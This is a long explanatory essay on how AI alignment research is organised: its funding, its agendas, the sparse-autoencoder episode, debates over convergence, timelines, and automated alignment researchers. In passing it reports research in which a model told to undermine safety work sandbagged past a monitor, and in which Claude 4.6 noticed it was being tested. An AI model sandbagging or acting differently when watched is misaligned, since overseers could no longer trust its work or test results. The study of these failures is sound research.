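The companies that build the most capable models also employ many of the people who study their safety. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat points out that the count comes without a definition of safety work. Arb Research puts the share below 5% at each of five large companies and below 1% at one of them.

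These employees can study models before release, examine their internal computations and use far more computing power than most universities have. Outsiders mostly have to use models with public weights, or query a company's model without seeing inside it. This makes it easier to pursue agendas that improve or examine present models than ones that assume a different kind of AI. A company can also redirect dozens of researchers at once, much as laboratory heads can in Kitcher's model.

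Company researchers still have some freedom to choose what they work on. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". The companies also publish less of the field's work than their prominence suggests. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the 2,328 conference papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so the three contributed to at most a tenth of them. Their unpublished work could be much larger than their published work.

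### A few funders and their advisers

One funder provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025. That is about 72% of the total from funders with a figure for that year, though some grants may be counted twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor has been Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $35 million.

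Funding may become less concentrated in 2026, because several funders other than Coefficient Giving are growing quickly. Coefficient Giving expects to allocate $1 billion, but this also covers other catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing for AI safety in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. That would make it the second-largest funder, and it is a major shareholder in OpenAI, whose models the field is supposed to make safe. These forecasts are rough. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) forecast that the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy would direct $350 million in 2026, but the November edition forecasts $200 million.

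Having more funds doesn't always mean having more independent donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Researchers rejected by one fund may therefore apply to another that is partly financed by the same donor. Different people will still judge their proposals, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on twelve part-time recommenders in three groups. About 40 other people can each approve small, fast grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000.

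Coefficient Giving usually finds projects through its own research instead of waiting for applications, and 43 of its grant staff work in teams focused on AI. Its priorities can change what the field does within a year or two. Longterm Wiki (2026) reports that 68% of its $28 million in recorded technical safety grants for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. That share partly reflects a single call for proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, which the funder, then named Open Philanthropy, issued in late 2023. In early 2025 it offered $40 million across a much broader set of 21 research areas. A funder this large can therefore increase the variety of research as well as reduce it, but researchers depend on a small staff to notice which work is missing.

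The philanthropic funders have less influence over the growing body of academic work. AI safety's share of accepted papers at the three conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 checked in 2026. The check probably missed some links, but most of the growth seems to have come from researchers outside the dedicated field. They have other sources of money, but they have to satisfy the same conference reviewers.

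### Mentors and publishable problems

Newcomers often enter the field through fellowships that last a few months. These programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows to finish in 2026, roughly three times the number of staff at dedicated technical organisations. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. In MATS, one of the best-known, fellows work with an established researcher, usually on a topic within that researcher's agenda. About 80% of its earlier participants went on to work in AI safety.

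An agenda with many mentors can train many newcomers, some of whom become mentors themselves. Similarly, in De Langhe and Greiff's simulations, standards with more adherents attracted more newcomers. Fellowships could support a wider range of research by reserving places for small agendas, but senior researchers are scarce, and a small agenda may have none free to supervise.

Fellows who want a permanent job also need results they can show an employer. This favours problems on which they can produce a paper in a few months over ones that need years of conceptual work. Arb Research admits that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning topics on which people can already write papers. Such reviews help newcomers choose what to work on, so leaving out agendas that are already hard to see may discourage people from joining them.

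### Attempts to widen the field

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund research outside the leading companies. It offers grants of up to £1 million and tries to attract people from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. The pooled fund now exceeds £27 million, according to Manifund. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and philanthropic funders. The project gives a public body a say in which neglected questions get funded, but it doesn't make the field financially independent of AI companies.

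Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations. It concentrates on a single alternative to the field's usual methods. It aims to build "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could help with research and check whether actions proposed by other AI systems are dangerous. Arb Research estimates that between one and ten people work on this agenda. It lists Coefficient Giving among the funders, which means that the field's largest funder also funds one of the main alternatives.

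AE Studio uses its own money to fund a team of about 15 that looks for promising ideas others have overlooked. It favours methods that would make models both safer and more capable, because companies would have a commercial reason to adopt them. One of its projects trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, on the theory that deception depends on keeping the two apart. In tests on a simple scenario, this reduced one 27-billion-parameter model's rate of deceptive answers from 100% to 9%. The result is encouraging for an unusual idea, but a model that stops giving deceptive answers in one scenario may still give them in others. The preference for commercially useful methods also leaves out neglected ideas that would make models safer but less capable.

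Refine, an incubator hosted by the alignment company Conjecture in 2022, tried to produce new agendas directly. Adam Shimi, who ran it, wanted researchers whose ideas differed from existing ones. Refine paid a small group of newcomers a salary for three months to develop their own research directions. Shimi concluded that they had learned a good deal about alignment but had not produced the kind of original agendas he was looking for. Conjecture did not run a second group. One participant, Tamsin Leake, later founded Orthogonal, a very small organisation that works on agent foundations.

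This outcome is weak evidence against incubators. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing a worthwhile new agenda, a group of five would still produce none 59% of the time. Three months is also a short time to learn a field and then depart from its existing approaches. Still, Refine suggests that choosing unconventional people and paying them is not enough to create variety quickly, so it may be easier to preserve an existing agenda than to replace it later.

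The Alignment Project and LawZero together raised about $66 million, less than a fifth of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025 alone. Small sums can still matter to agendas that few people work on. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Manifund's figures don't show how many of the rejected proposals were good, but the agenda was evidently not small only because few people were interested.

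### The rise and retreat of sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is one of the largest areas of alignment research, and for about two years many of its researchers worked on one technique. Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers use to separate them. It converts the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers x, into a few active "features" from a very large dictionary. It then uses those features to rebuild an approximate copy, x̂. In the basic version, researchers train it to minimise

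‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to one recognisable concept. They could then find a feature for deception, for example, and watch for it while the model ran.

In October 2023, Anthropic researchers extracted thousands of features from a tiny model with 512 neurons in its middle layer, and people could make sense of many of them. In May 2024, they extracted millions from one of the company's commercial models. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and claimed to be it. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Google DeepMind then released more than 400 trained autoencoders for its open models,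 which spared outsiders most of the computing costs.

Autoencoders also showed problems early on. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's copy, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the copy had evidently lost a lot of information. In one large later test, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. This made it harder to believe that the features were the model's own basic concepts. Other researchers obtained seemingly interpretable features from untrained networks with random weights.

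Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the technique helped with a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including those written to trick a model into ignoring its rules. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns one weighted sum of the model's internal activity from labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of messages absent from its training data. A single autoencoder feature did far worse. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of messages but did clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

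In March 2025 the team published these results and said it would give lower priority to fundamental work on sparse autoencoders. It planned to put more effort into other ways of understanding models, such as studying what changes when developers retrain them. The team had still found sparse autoencoders helpful for exploring data and spotting misleading patterns in the training examples.

The rush into sparse autoencoders resembled herding in some ways. Arb Research estimates that 50 to 100 people were working on the technique in 2025 and describes the technique's funders as "everyone, roughly". It lists 44 publications on the technique for that year, more than for any other agenda except attacks on models. Researchers could compare autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity and how few features they used, but neither measure shows whether the features help make a model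 safer.

But many people would have joined even without herding, because the first results were impressive, the problem was important and free tools made it easy to start. In Kitcher's model, a community should also send more people to an approach when its prospects improve. A stronger criticism is that the decisive comparison came late. Linear probes had existed since at least 2016, so someone could have run a similar test soon after the first large autoencoders appeared. If 50 to 100 people had worked on the technique for the whole 17 months between Anthropic's first results and DeepMind's announcement, they would have spent roughly 70 to 140 person-years on it. The true total was probably lower, since the agenda was still growing. Much of the work also produced tools and findings that remain useful.

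DeepMind's retreat from autoencoders looks more like healthy correction. A team that had invested heavily in the technique tested it against a simple competing method, published an unwelcome result and changed its plans. This was probably easier for DeepMind, which could move its researchers to other work instead of laying them off, than it would have been for a small group whose only grant was for autoencoders.

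Some researchers kept working on sparse autoencoders, whereas scientists in Zollman's model may all abandon an approach at once after bad news. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that made a model behave badly across many tasks after it was trained on a narrow one. Anthropic continued to develop related methods for tracing a model's computations, and DeepMind itself released a new set of autoencoders for outside researchers in December 2025. This work matters because the harmful-intent test favoured probes in one respect. A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, while an autoencoder might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to label.

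## Should alignment research converge?

Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether their field has too many agendas or too few. Hardly anyone proposes that everyone work on a single agenda. Those who want more agreement mostly want it on which problems matter and what would count as progress, while critics who want more variety mostly complain that the popular agendas have too much in common.

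### Arguments for spreading out

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, compared the field to an investor who should not bet everything on one company. Nobody knew how future AI systems would work, so she wanted research teams to start from different assumptions, in the hope that some would be right. Teams disagreed, for example, about how closely future systems would resemble current ones. If the resemblance is close, researchers can test safety methods on current systems; otherwise they have to reason from first principles or design a different kind of system. Teams also disagreed about whether to state rules for a system directly or have it learn from human feedback, and whether one unified system would be safer than many separately trained parts that check one another.

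On this view, an agenda is worthwhile if it covers a reasonable assumption that other agendas leave out, even if most researchers doubt it. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose theoretical work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She wrote in 2017, before large language models dominated the field. Researchers now have a much better idea of what companies will build next, so the assumption that future systems will resemble current ones looks safer for the near future. It could still fail for systems far more capable than their supervisors.

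In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi argued that because no existing approach looked like a full solution, the field needed "productive mistakes" from many angles, which later researchers could combine. He blamed mentoring for the lack of variety, since newcomers who learn from an established researcher also absorb that person's view of the problem and then find it hard to imagine another. His incubator, Refine, therefore used a generalist mentor who was not recruiting for an agenda of his own.

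In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi partly blamed Refine's failure to produce original agendas on his recruiting, since he had advertised on websites whose readers were already similar. He also came to doubt the goal of training people to invent agendas, because it left them to work out what would actually solve alignment. He decided to work on that question himself.

The independent researcher John Wentworth made a harsher complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), comparing most of the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He explained the pattern with two imaginary newcomers. Alice tries to find a way to make a model report what it knows even if someone has tampered with its sensors. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to other work. Bob studies debate between AI systems, produces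 some small results and keeps his funding.

This kind of selection can have a large effect even if nobody is timid. Suppose half of all newcomers start on hard problems and half on easy ones. If 10% of those on hard problems and 60% of those on easy ones continue, one in seven of the remaining researchers will be working on hard problems. Wentworth thinks many researchers also flinch from hard problems when they see no way to begin. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, and to let them form a mostly separate community.

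He conceded that selection would favour easy problems whether or not they were the right ones, so his model can't show that the field has gone wrong. A critical reviewer of the essay replied that much of what he described was a sensible preference for solvable problems. Peirce's rule supports this up to a point, since under it a funder should begin where the returns are highest. But the returns have to count towards the final goal, and researchers disagree about whether Bob's results do. *PSA*, a post by two safety researchers, observes that little work is unarguably and directly about aligning superintelligent systems, but takes no position on whether that is bad.

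*What just happened?* (2026) adds that the dominant agendas helped companies build powerful AI sooner. Researchers at OpenAI who wanted to make models safer trained them on human feedback, and some worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. ChatGPT came directly out of this work. In one comparison, people preferred the answers of a model trained on feedback to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on human feedback, has argued that it made little difference to ChatGPT's impact. The post does not claim certainty that speeding up AI was harmful. If it was harmful, adding people to a popular agenda could leave the world worse off, much as a false consensus has a negative value in Kitcher's model of theories.

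### Arguments for more agreement

Nate Soares of MIRI has worried that alignment researchers do not "stack". If they did, four times as many skilled people would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each talented newcomer instead starts a new line of research that doesn't speed up anyone else's. Soares considers this normal for a young field and is not calling for convergence, but he points out a limit to adding research agendas. If every agenda would succeed but needs 30 years, starting more of them will not bring a solution any sooner.

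Soares accepts that real agendas would take different amounts of time. Suppose each could take anywhere from 10 to 50 years, with every length equally likely. One agenda takes 30 years on average. The fastest of four takes 18 and the fastest of nine takes 14, but the average can't fall below 10, however many agendas there are. The first few new agendas therefore save a lot of time, and later ones save very little. By then, the field gains more from people who can speed up an existing agenda. Extra researchers seem to speed up interpretability and scalable oversight, which many groups pursue at once, more than they speed up the theoretical programmes Soares mostly had in mind.

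In Filan and Wentworth's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth said that researchers' views tend to converge the longer they stay in the field, without anyone organising the agreement. He, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had started from very different places, yet all three were now studying where people's abstract concepts come from. He called this "convergent evolution". Some readers have taken it as a good sign, though he did not say it was one.

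Agreement among researchers is stronger evidence when they reached it independently. Suppose one of ten candidate problems is crucial, and each researcher has a 40% chance of choosing it and otherwise chooses at random among the other nine. If three researchers independently choose the same problem, there is a 96% chance that it is the crucial one. If all three adopted the choice of a teacher who is no better at choosing, the chance is still 40%. Wentworth's case lies in between. He came to alignment through problems in biology and economics, but he had also followed MIRI's work for years and attended its summer programme in 2019. People who reached other conclusions may also have left, which would increase agreement among those who stayed.

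*Disagreements about Alignment* (2022) argues more deliberately for agreement. It asks researchers to agree on whether each agenda, if it succeeded, would contribute to aligning an AI system at least as capable as a person. They need not work in similar directions or agree on which agenda is most promising. In most sciences, experiments eventually settle such disputes, but alignment researchers can't yet experiment on the systems they are worried about, and they may have only one chance to get the first of those systems right. They also disagree about how much they can learn from present models. Their views range from expecting a method that works on present models to work on later ones to thinking that its success is no evidence about later ones.

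The essay therefore argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their agendas and invite others to challenge them. It cites as a model Stuart Armstrong's work on learning human values from behaviour. Armstrong argued that the same behaviour is compatible with any values unless one also makes assumptions about how people fall short of acting on them. That result affects every agenda for inferring values from behaviour alone. The essay acknowledges that such scrutiny takes researchers away from other work, and that if people defer too much, one person's poor judgement could end a promising approach. Criticism that identifies a specific false assumption carries less of that risk than a general verdict that an agenda is hopeless.

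Governments and companies have looked for agreement on a larger scale. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss a draft list of research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) divides the final list into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. It defines its terms only to avoid confusion, without claiming that its definitions are better than others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse. Both lists rely on defence in depth, in which several imperfect protections back one another up.

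Researchers can all support such a list while disagreeing about which items will work, so agreement on the list is not convergence on a solution. A list can even help a small agenda. The 2026 list includes using AI systems without goals of their own as safeguards for those that act independently, which closely resembles the Scientist AI agenda that only a handful of people pursue. (Yoshua Bengio, who leads that agenda, sits on the steering committee.) But the organisers revised the lists over several rounds of comments to find points of broad agreement. That process favours items that few people object to, which may not be the items that most need more researchers.

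### Several paradigms and several goals

Researchers often describe alignment as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it lacks a shared framework of the kind Kuhn described. Koen Holtman, an alignment researcher, objects that it already has paradigms. He says that interpretability has the support of mainstream machine learning, and that agent foundations works as a paradigm within the overlapping effective altruist and rationalist communities. He hears the term "pre-paradigmatic" almost exclusively from members of those two communities.

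Holtman suspects that people keep calling alignment research pre-paradigmatic because it is convenient. Some funders have said they want to support pre-paradigmatic research, which gives the people they fund a reason never to settle on a framework. Someone who thinks every existing paradigm is fundamentally flawed also has no need to read other people's work. Holtman calls this a working thesis, and he has a stake in it, because he has published work within a paradigm and thinks forum readers undervalue such work. If he is right, alignment is more like several small sciences that share a name than like the study of electricity before Franklin. Researchers would then gain more from reading one another's work than from waiting for a common framework.

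Alignment researchers may not all want the same result. In their *Position* paper of June 2026, Tushita Jha, Rory Svarc and Mateusz Bagiński distinguish three ideals that researchers call alignment. An AI system might be aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend, if it does not worsen harmful trends in society, or if it does not pursue goals that would lead it to take control from people. Work that serves one ideal can harm another. Reducing a model's false statements makes it more reliable and less likely to spread misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which people who fear a takeover may not want without other safeguards. A model that better understands its own situation may make fewer mistakes, but it may also be better at detecting tests and hiding its capabilities.

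Jha and colleagues consider the reply that such conflicts are rare in practice. They agree that some projects can serve more than one ideal. Filtering training data, for example, may help prevent both social harms and a takeover, with little loss of the abilities that make a model reliable. But they have found no published argument that the ideals generally fit together, and they haven't measured how often the ideals conflict. They propose that others test, for example, whether reducing false statements also makes models better at scheming. Their main example applies to almost anything that makes AI more capable, so it is a stronger objection to careless progress in general than to any particular alignment agenda. Still, people who want different results won't settle on one agenda just by comparing evidence about what works.

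### Why counting agendas misleads

A long list of agendas can give a false impression of safety. As an illustration, suppose a field has ten agendas that all depend on one premise, which has a 0.6 probability of being true. If it is true, each agenda independently has an even chance of success. If it is false, they all fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is

0.6 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) = 0.599

Each agenda alone has a 0.3 chance of success. Ten fully independent agendas with that chance would have a 0.972 chance of at least one success. The ten that share a premise are less likely to produce a success than three independent ones.

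An eleventh agenda of the same kind would add only 0.0003. An agenda that does not need the premise, with a 0.2 chance of success, would add 0.08 because it could succeed in the 40% of cases where the premise is false. Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance, such an agenda would add slightly more than the eleventh. This calculation quantifies Krakovna's argument and explains why Shimi's participants could have started five new agendas without making the field much safer.

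The advantage of the independent agenda depends on how doubtful the premise is. If the premise's probability were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the independent agenda would add about 0.01. Disputes about whether to fund an unpopular agenda are therefore often disputes about a premise, such as the claim that methods that work on present models will keep working on stronger ones. Someone who is nearly certain of that claim has little reason to fund the alternative.

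Researchers can also test a premise directly. In a discussion of *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, an essay on Kitcher's paper, a chemist pointed out that supporters of phlogiston and of oxygen would often have run the same experiments, since both needed results that could separate the theories. The essayist replied that rival camps can't always share experiments, since geologists who think a meteor killed the dinosaurs dig at different sites from those who blame volcanoes. Alignment researchers whose agendas share a premise are like the chemists, because one good experiment on that premise would inform all of them.

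### Where the models fit badly

Alignment researchers may not recognise the right answer when they find it, as Kitcher's chemists do. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 4.6's output frequently included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A weakness like this affects every agenda whose success is measured by how models behave in tests.

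More agendas can make the final choice harder. Suppose that exactly one of ten agendas works, and that a test always passes that one but also passes each of the others 20% of the time. A developer who chooses at random among the agendas that pass will pick the one that works only 45% of the time. If the test passed each of the others only 2% of the time, the developer would pick the right one 91% of the time. A field that pursues many agendas therefore has a greater need for good tests, which is one reason to agree on how to evaluate agendas without agreeing on a solution.

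Kitcher also assumed that one success was enough, but alignment may need several agendas to succeed together, for instance a training method that gives a model good goals and a way to check that it has them. In the earlier example, the best split of 20 researchers was 13 and 7. If the field needs both approaches, and their successes are independent, the best split becomes 10 and 10, whatever their ceilings are. If one approach's chance of success rises more slowly as people join, it should get more than half of them. A neglected agenda may therefore deserve many more researchers than its own chance of success would justify, provided that the popular ones are useless without it.

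In the models, failure only wastes time. Scientists in Zollman's simulations who abandon the better treatment go on using the old one. But a powerful AI system that escapes human control might leave no chance to try again. This strengthens the case for variety in research, where a failed agenda wastes only effort and one good idea is enough. It can reverse the case for variety in deployment, where every system may need to be safe. Suppose five developers each rely on a different method with a 90% chance of being safe, and a single failure anywhere would be irreversible. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all five are safe is 59%. If the developers all use the same method, and it works for all of them or none, the chance is 90%. When people can recover from a failure, variety becomes useful again, because a single flaw won't affect every system at once.

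Developers also can't wait for researchers to agree, because they have to choose some method for every model they release. Bengio and colleagues note that regulations and companies' own commitments already make such decisions depend on risk assessments. *Disagreements about Alignment* warns that developers may reach the critical moment without a consensus, and suggests learning from fields such as international relations, where people must act without decisive experiments. A developer can use a method without believing it is the best, just as a scientist can pursue a theory without believing it. It can also combine several methods for defence in depth.

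But as engineers reuse a method from release to release, they improve it, build tools around it and learn its faults, while rival methods stay as they were. A temporary choice could become locked in this way even if researchers never agreed on it. Developers could reduce the risk by trying at least one rival method on each new model, even if they don't plan to use it. Outsiders usually can't run that comparison before a model's release.

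## Do short AI timelines justify concentrating effort?

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will match or exceed human experts at most tasks. Researchers who expect this within a few years can argue for concentrating on a few agendas on the grounds that exploration is useful only if enough time remains to use the results.

A bandit problem with a fixed end illustrates this. Suppose a team gets five useful results a month from a familiar method. An unfamiliar method has a one-in-four chance of yielding eight a month and otherwise yields none, and a month's trial will reveal which. During the trial, the team can expect two results instead of five. If the method is good, the team gains three extra results in each remaining month. Since the chance of this is one in four, the expected gain is 0.75 results a month. With five months left, including the trial, the expected gain and loss cancel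 out. With a year left, the trial gains about five results on average, and with three months left it loses one and a half.

This example counts every result equally, whereas alignment researchers may only need a working solution by a certain date. Kitcher's model fits that situation better, but it needs extending. Kitcher assumed that the ratio between two methods' chances of success is the same over any time interval, so a deadline reduces both chances in the same proportion and leaves the best split unchanged. If progress instead depends on person-years of work, then k, which measures how quickly a method's chance of success rises as workers are added, falls in proportion to the time available.

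The condition for dividing a workforce was ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN. In the earlier example with 20 researchers and ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, the left side was 0.69 and the right side was 2. Suppose k is proportional to the time available, and was 0.1 because the researchers had ten years. With only three years, k drops to 0.03 and the right side to 0.6, so they should all join the stronger approach. Dividing them is better only if they have more than about three and a half years.

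| Researchers and time | k | Chance if everyone joins the stronger approach | Best split | Chance with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for ten years | 0.1 | 0.519 | 13 and 7 | 0.588 |
| 20 for three years | 0.03 | 0.271 | 20 and 0 | 0.271 |
| 60 for three years | 0.03 | 0.501 | 42 and 18 | 0.555 |

Tripling the workforce makes dividing it worthwhile again, because 60 people put in 180 person-years over three years, almost as many as 20 people put in over ten. People and time are less interchangeable in real research, since some steps have to wait for the results of others.

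Researchers who don't know their deadline have more reason to divide their effort than researchers who know it is short. Suppose three years and ten years are equally likely, and nobody can change approach later. The best split of 20 people is then 15 and 5. Compared with putting everyone on the stronger approach, this split lowers the chance of success from 27.1% to 25.9% if the deadline is short, but raises it from 51.9% to 58.4% if the deadline is long. The loss under the short deadline is small because 20 people can't achieve much in three years, even if they all work on the same approach.

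If researchers can switch approaches, they could instead all start on the stronger one and turn to the other once they know there is time. This works only if the field doesn't lose the people who understand the second approach in the meantime.

### How much time forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their various methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

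The biggest influence on this forecast was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. But it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, so the forecast depends heavily on an uncertain estimate.

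The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites, among other reasons, Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

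Other forecasters expect to wait longer. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. That date isn't directly comparable with the others, because full automation presumably includes physical work that AI research doesn't require. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports one of the most alarming estimates, Christiano's one-in-three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

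Forecasts have also shifted a lot within a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Even their most aggressive model at the time gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred from METR's report three months later.

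The November forecasts fall on both sides of the three-and-a-half-year line on the table's invented scale. A researcher who trusts the AI Futures Project would put everyone on the stronger approach, while one who trusts Erdil would split researchers between the two approaches. Someone who gives weight to both forecasts should keep at least a minority on the second approach. A field that reorganised after every new forecast would have changed direction more than once in 2026.

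### Preparing for an early date

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) whether a year of work is worth more now or later. Work aimed at a specific problem is often better done late, when people can see more clearly what they need. Some other work is better done early, such as setting a field's direction before it becomes hard to change, improving one's own skills, and recruiting people who will multiply the effort. If powerful AI is only a year or two away, it is mostly too late for these investments, and Ord's argument favours direct work on the systems that companies are about to build.

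In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for giving extra attention to the possibility that AI arrives early, even if that is unlikely. If AI arrives late, many more people will have worked on the problem, but if it arrives early, only those working now can help. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI arrives after the field has done 100 person-years of work, and a 90% chance that it arrives after 2,100 person-years. If every doubling of the work helps equally, one more person-year aimed at the early case is worth more than twice as much as one aimed at the late case.

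Researchers can use that argument to decide which dates to prepare for, but not how many agendas to pursue. It also holds only if work on the early case can still make a difference, which becomes harder to believe as the date approaches.

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, asked companies and researchers to write down concrete plans for what they would do if AI could replace a leading company's top researchers by 2027. His own sketch did not rely on major breakthroughs. He prioritized keeping models' written reasoning readable and honest, monitoring models, limiting the harm a misaligned one could do, testing for scheming and protecting model weights from theft. He put interpretability and scalable oversight in a second, less essential group.

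Even a plan for very short timelines therefore includes several lines of work. They are meant to back one another up, so keeping only the most promising would remove that protection. But nearly all of them assume that the dangerous systems will resemble current ones, so they are less diverse than they appear.

### Automated alignment research

AI agents could expand the alignment workforce much faster than recruitment can. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would try to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. By 2025, laboratories were using agents for parts of this work. Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI system plays out scenarios designed to make another misbehave. Anthropic also tested the risk of sabotage. *Automated researchers can subtly sandbag* (2025) reported that a model told to undermine safety research could do so in ways a monitoring model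 did not always catch.

In 2026 Anthropic gave agents larger problems. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an experiment in which Claude looked for good ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones. The company's next study covered ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and ignoring rules when tricked.

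In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each of ten alignment faults. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about half an hour, and measured its improvement on several public tests. Then they tried again. For all ten faults, the best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and these methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

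Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and gave each researcher up to eight hours to develop one. The agents beat the best human idea on every fault, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost only about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150.

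In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The agent had used the same kind of audit to choose its methods, so the score probably overstates how well they worked. The test is still relevant because laboratories will need to supervise stronger models with weaker ones if they want each generation to help align the next.

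#### More workers or more copies?

The agents tended to use similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an idea that built on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used one family of training techniques. In both cases the agents followed the dominant literature, much as simulated researchers become more alike when they share an AI adviser.

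This did little visible harm. Groups of agents that explored more widely did not score better, and on two faults the agents switched to another technique when it began to do better. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method did much better in the audit for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. Sharing seems to have helped. Agents with a forum for reading one another's results closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model's sycophancy score and a perfect score, while agents without one closed 17.1%. That comparison rests on single runs, but it fits the earlier evidence that sharing is fairly safe when feedback is quick and reliable.

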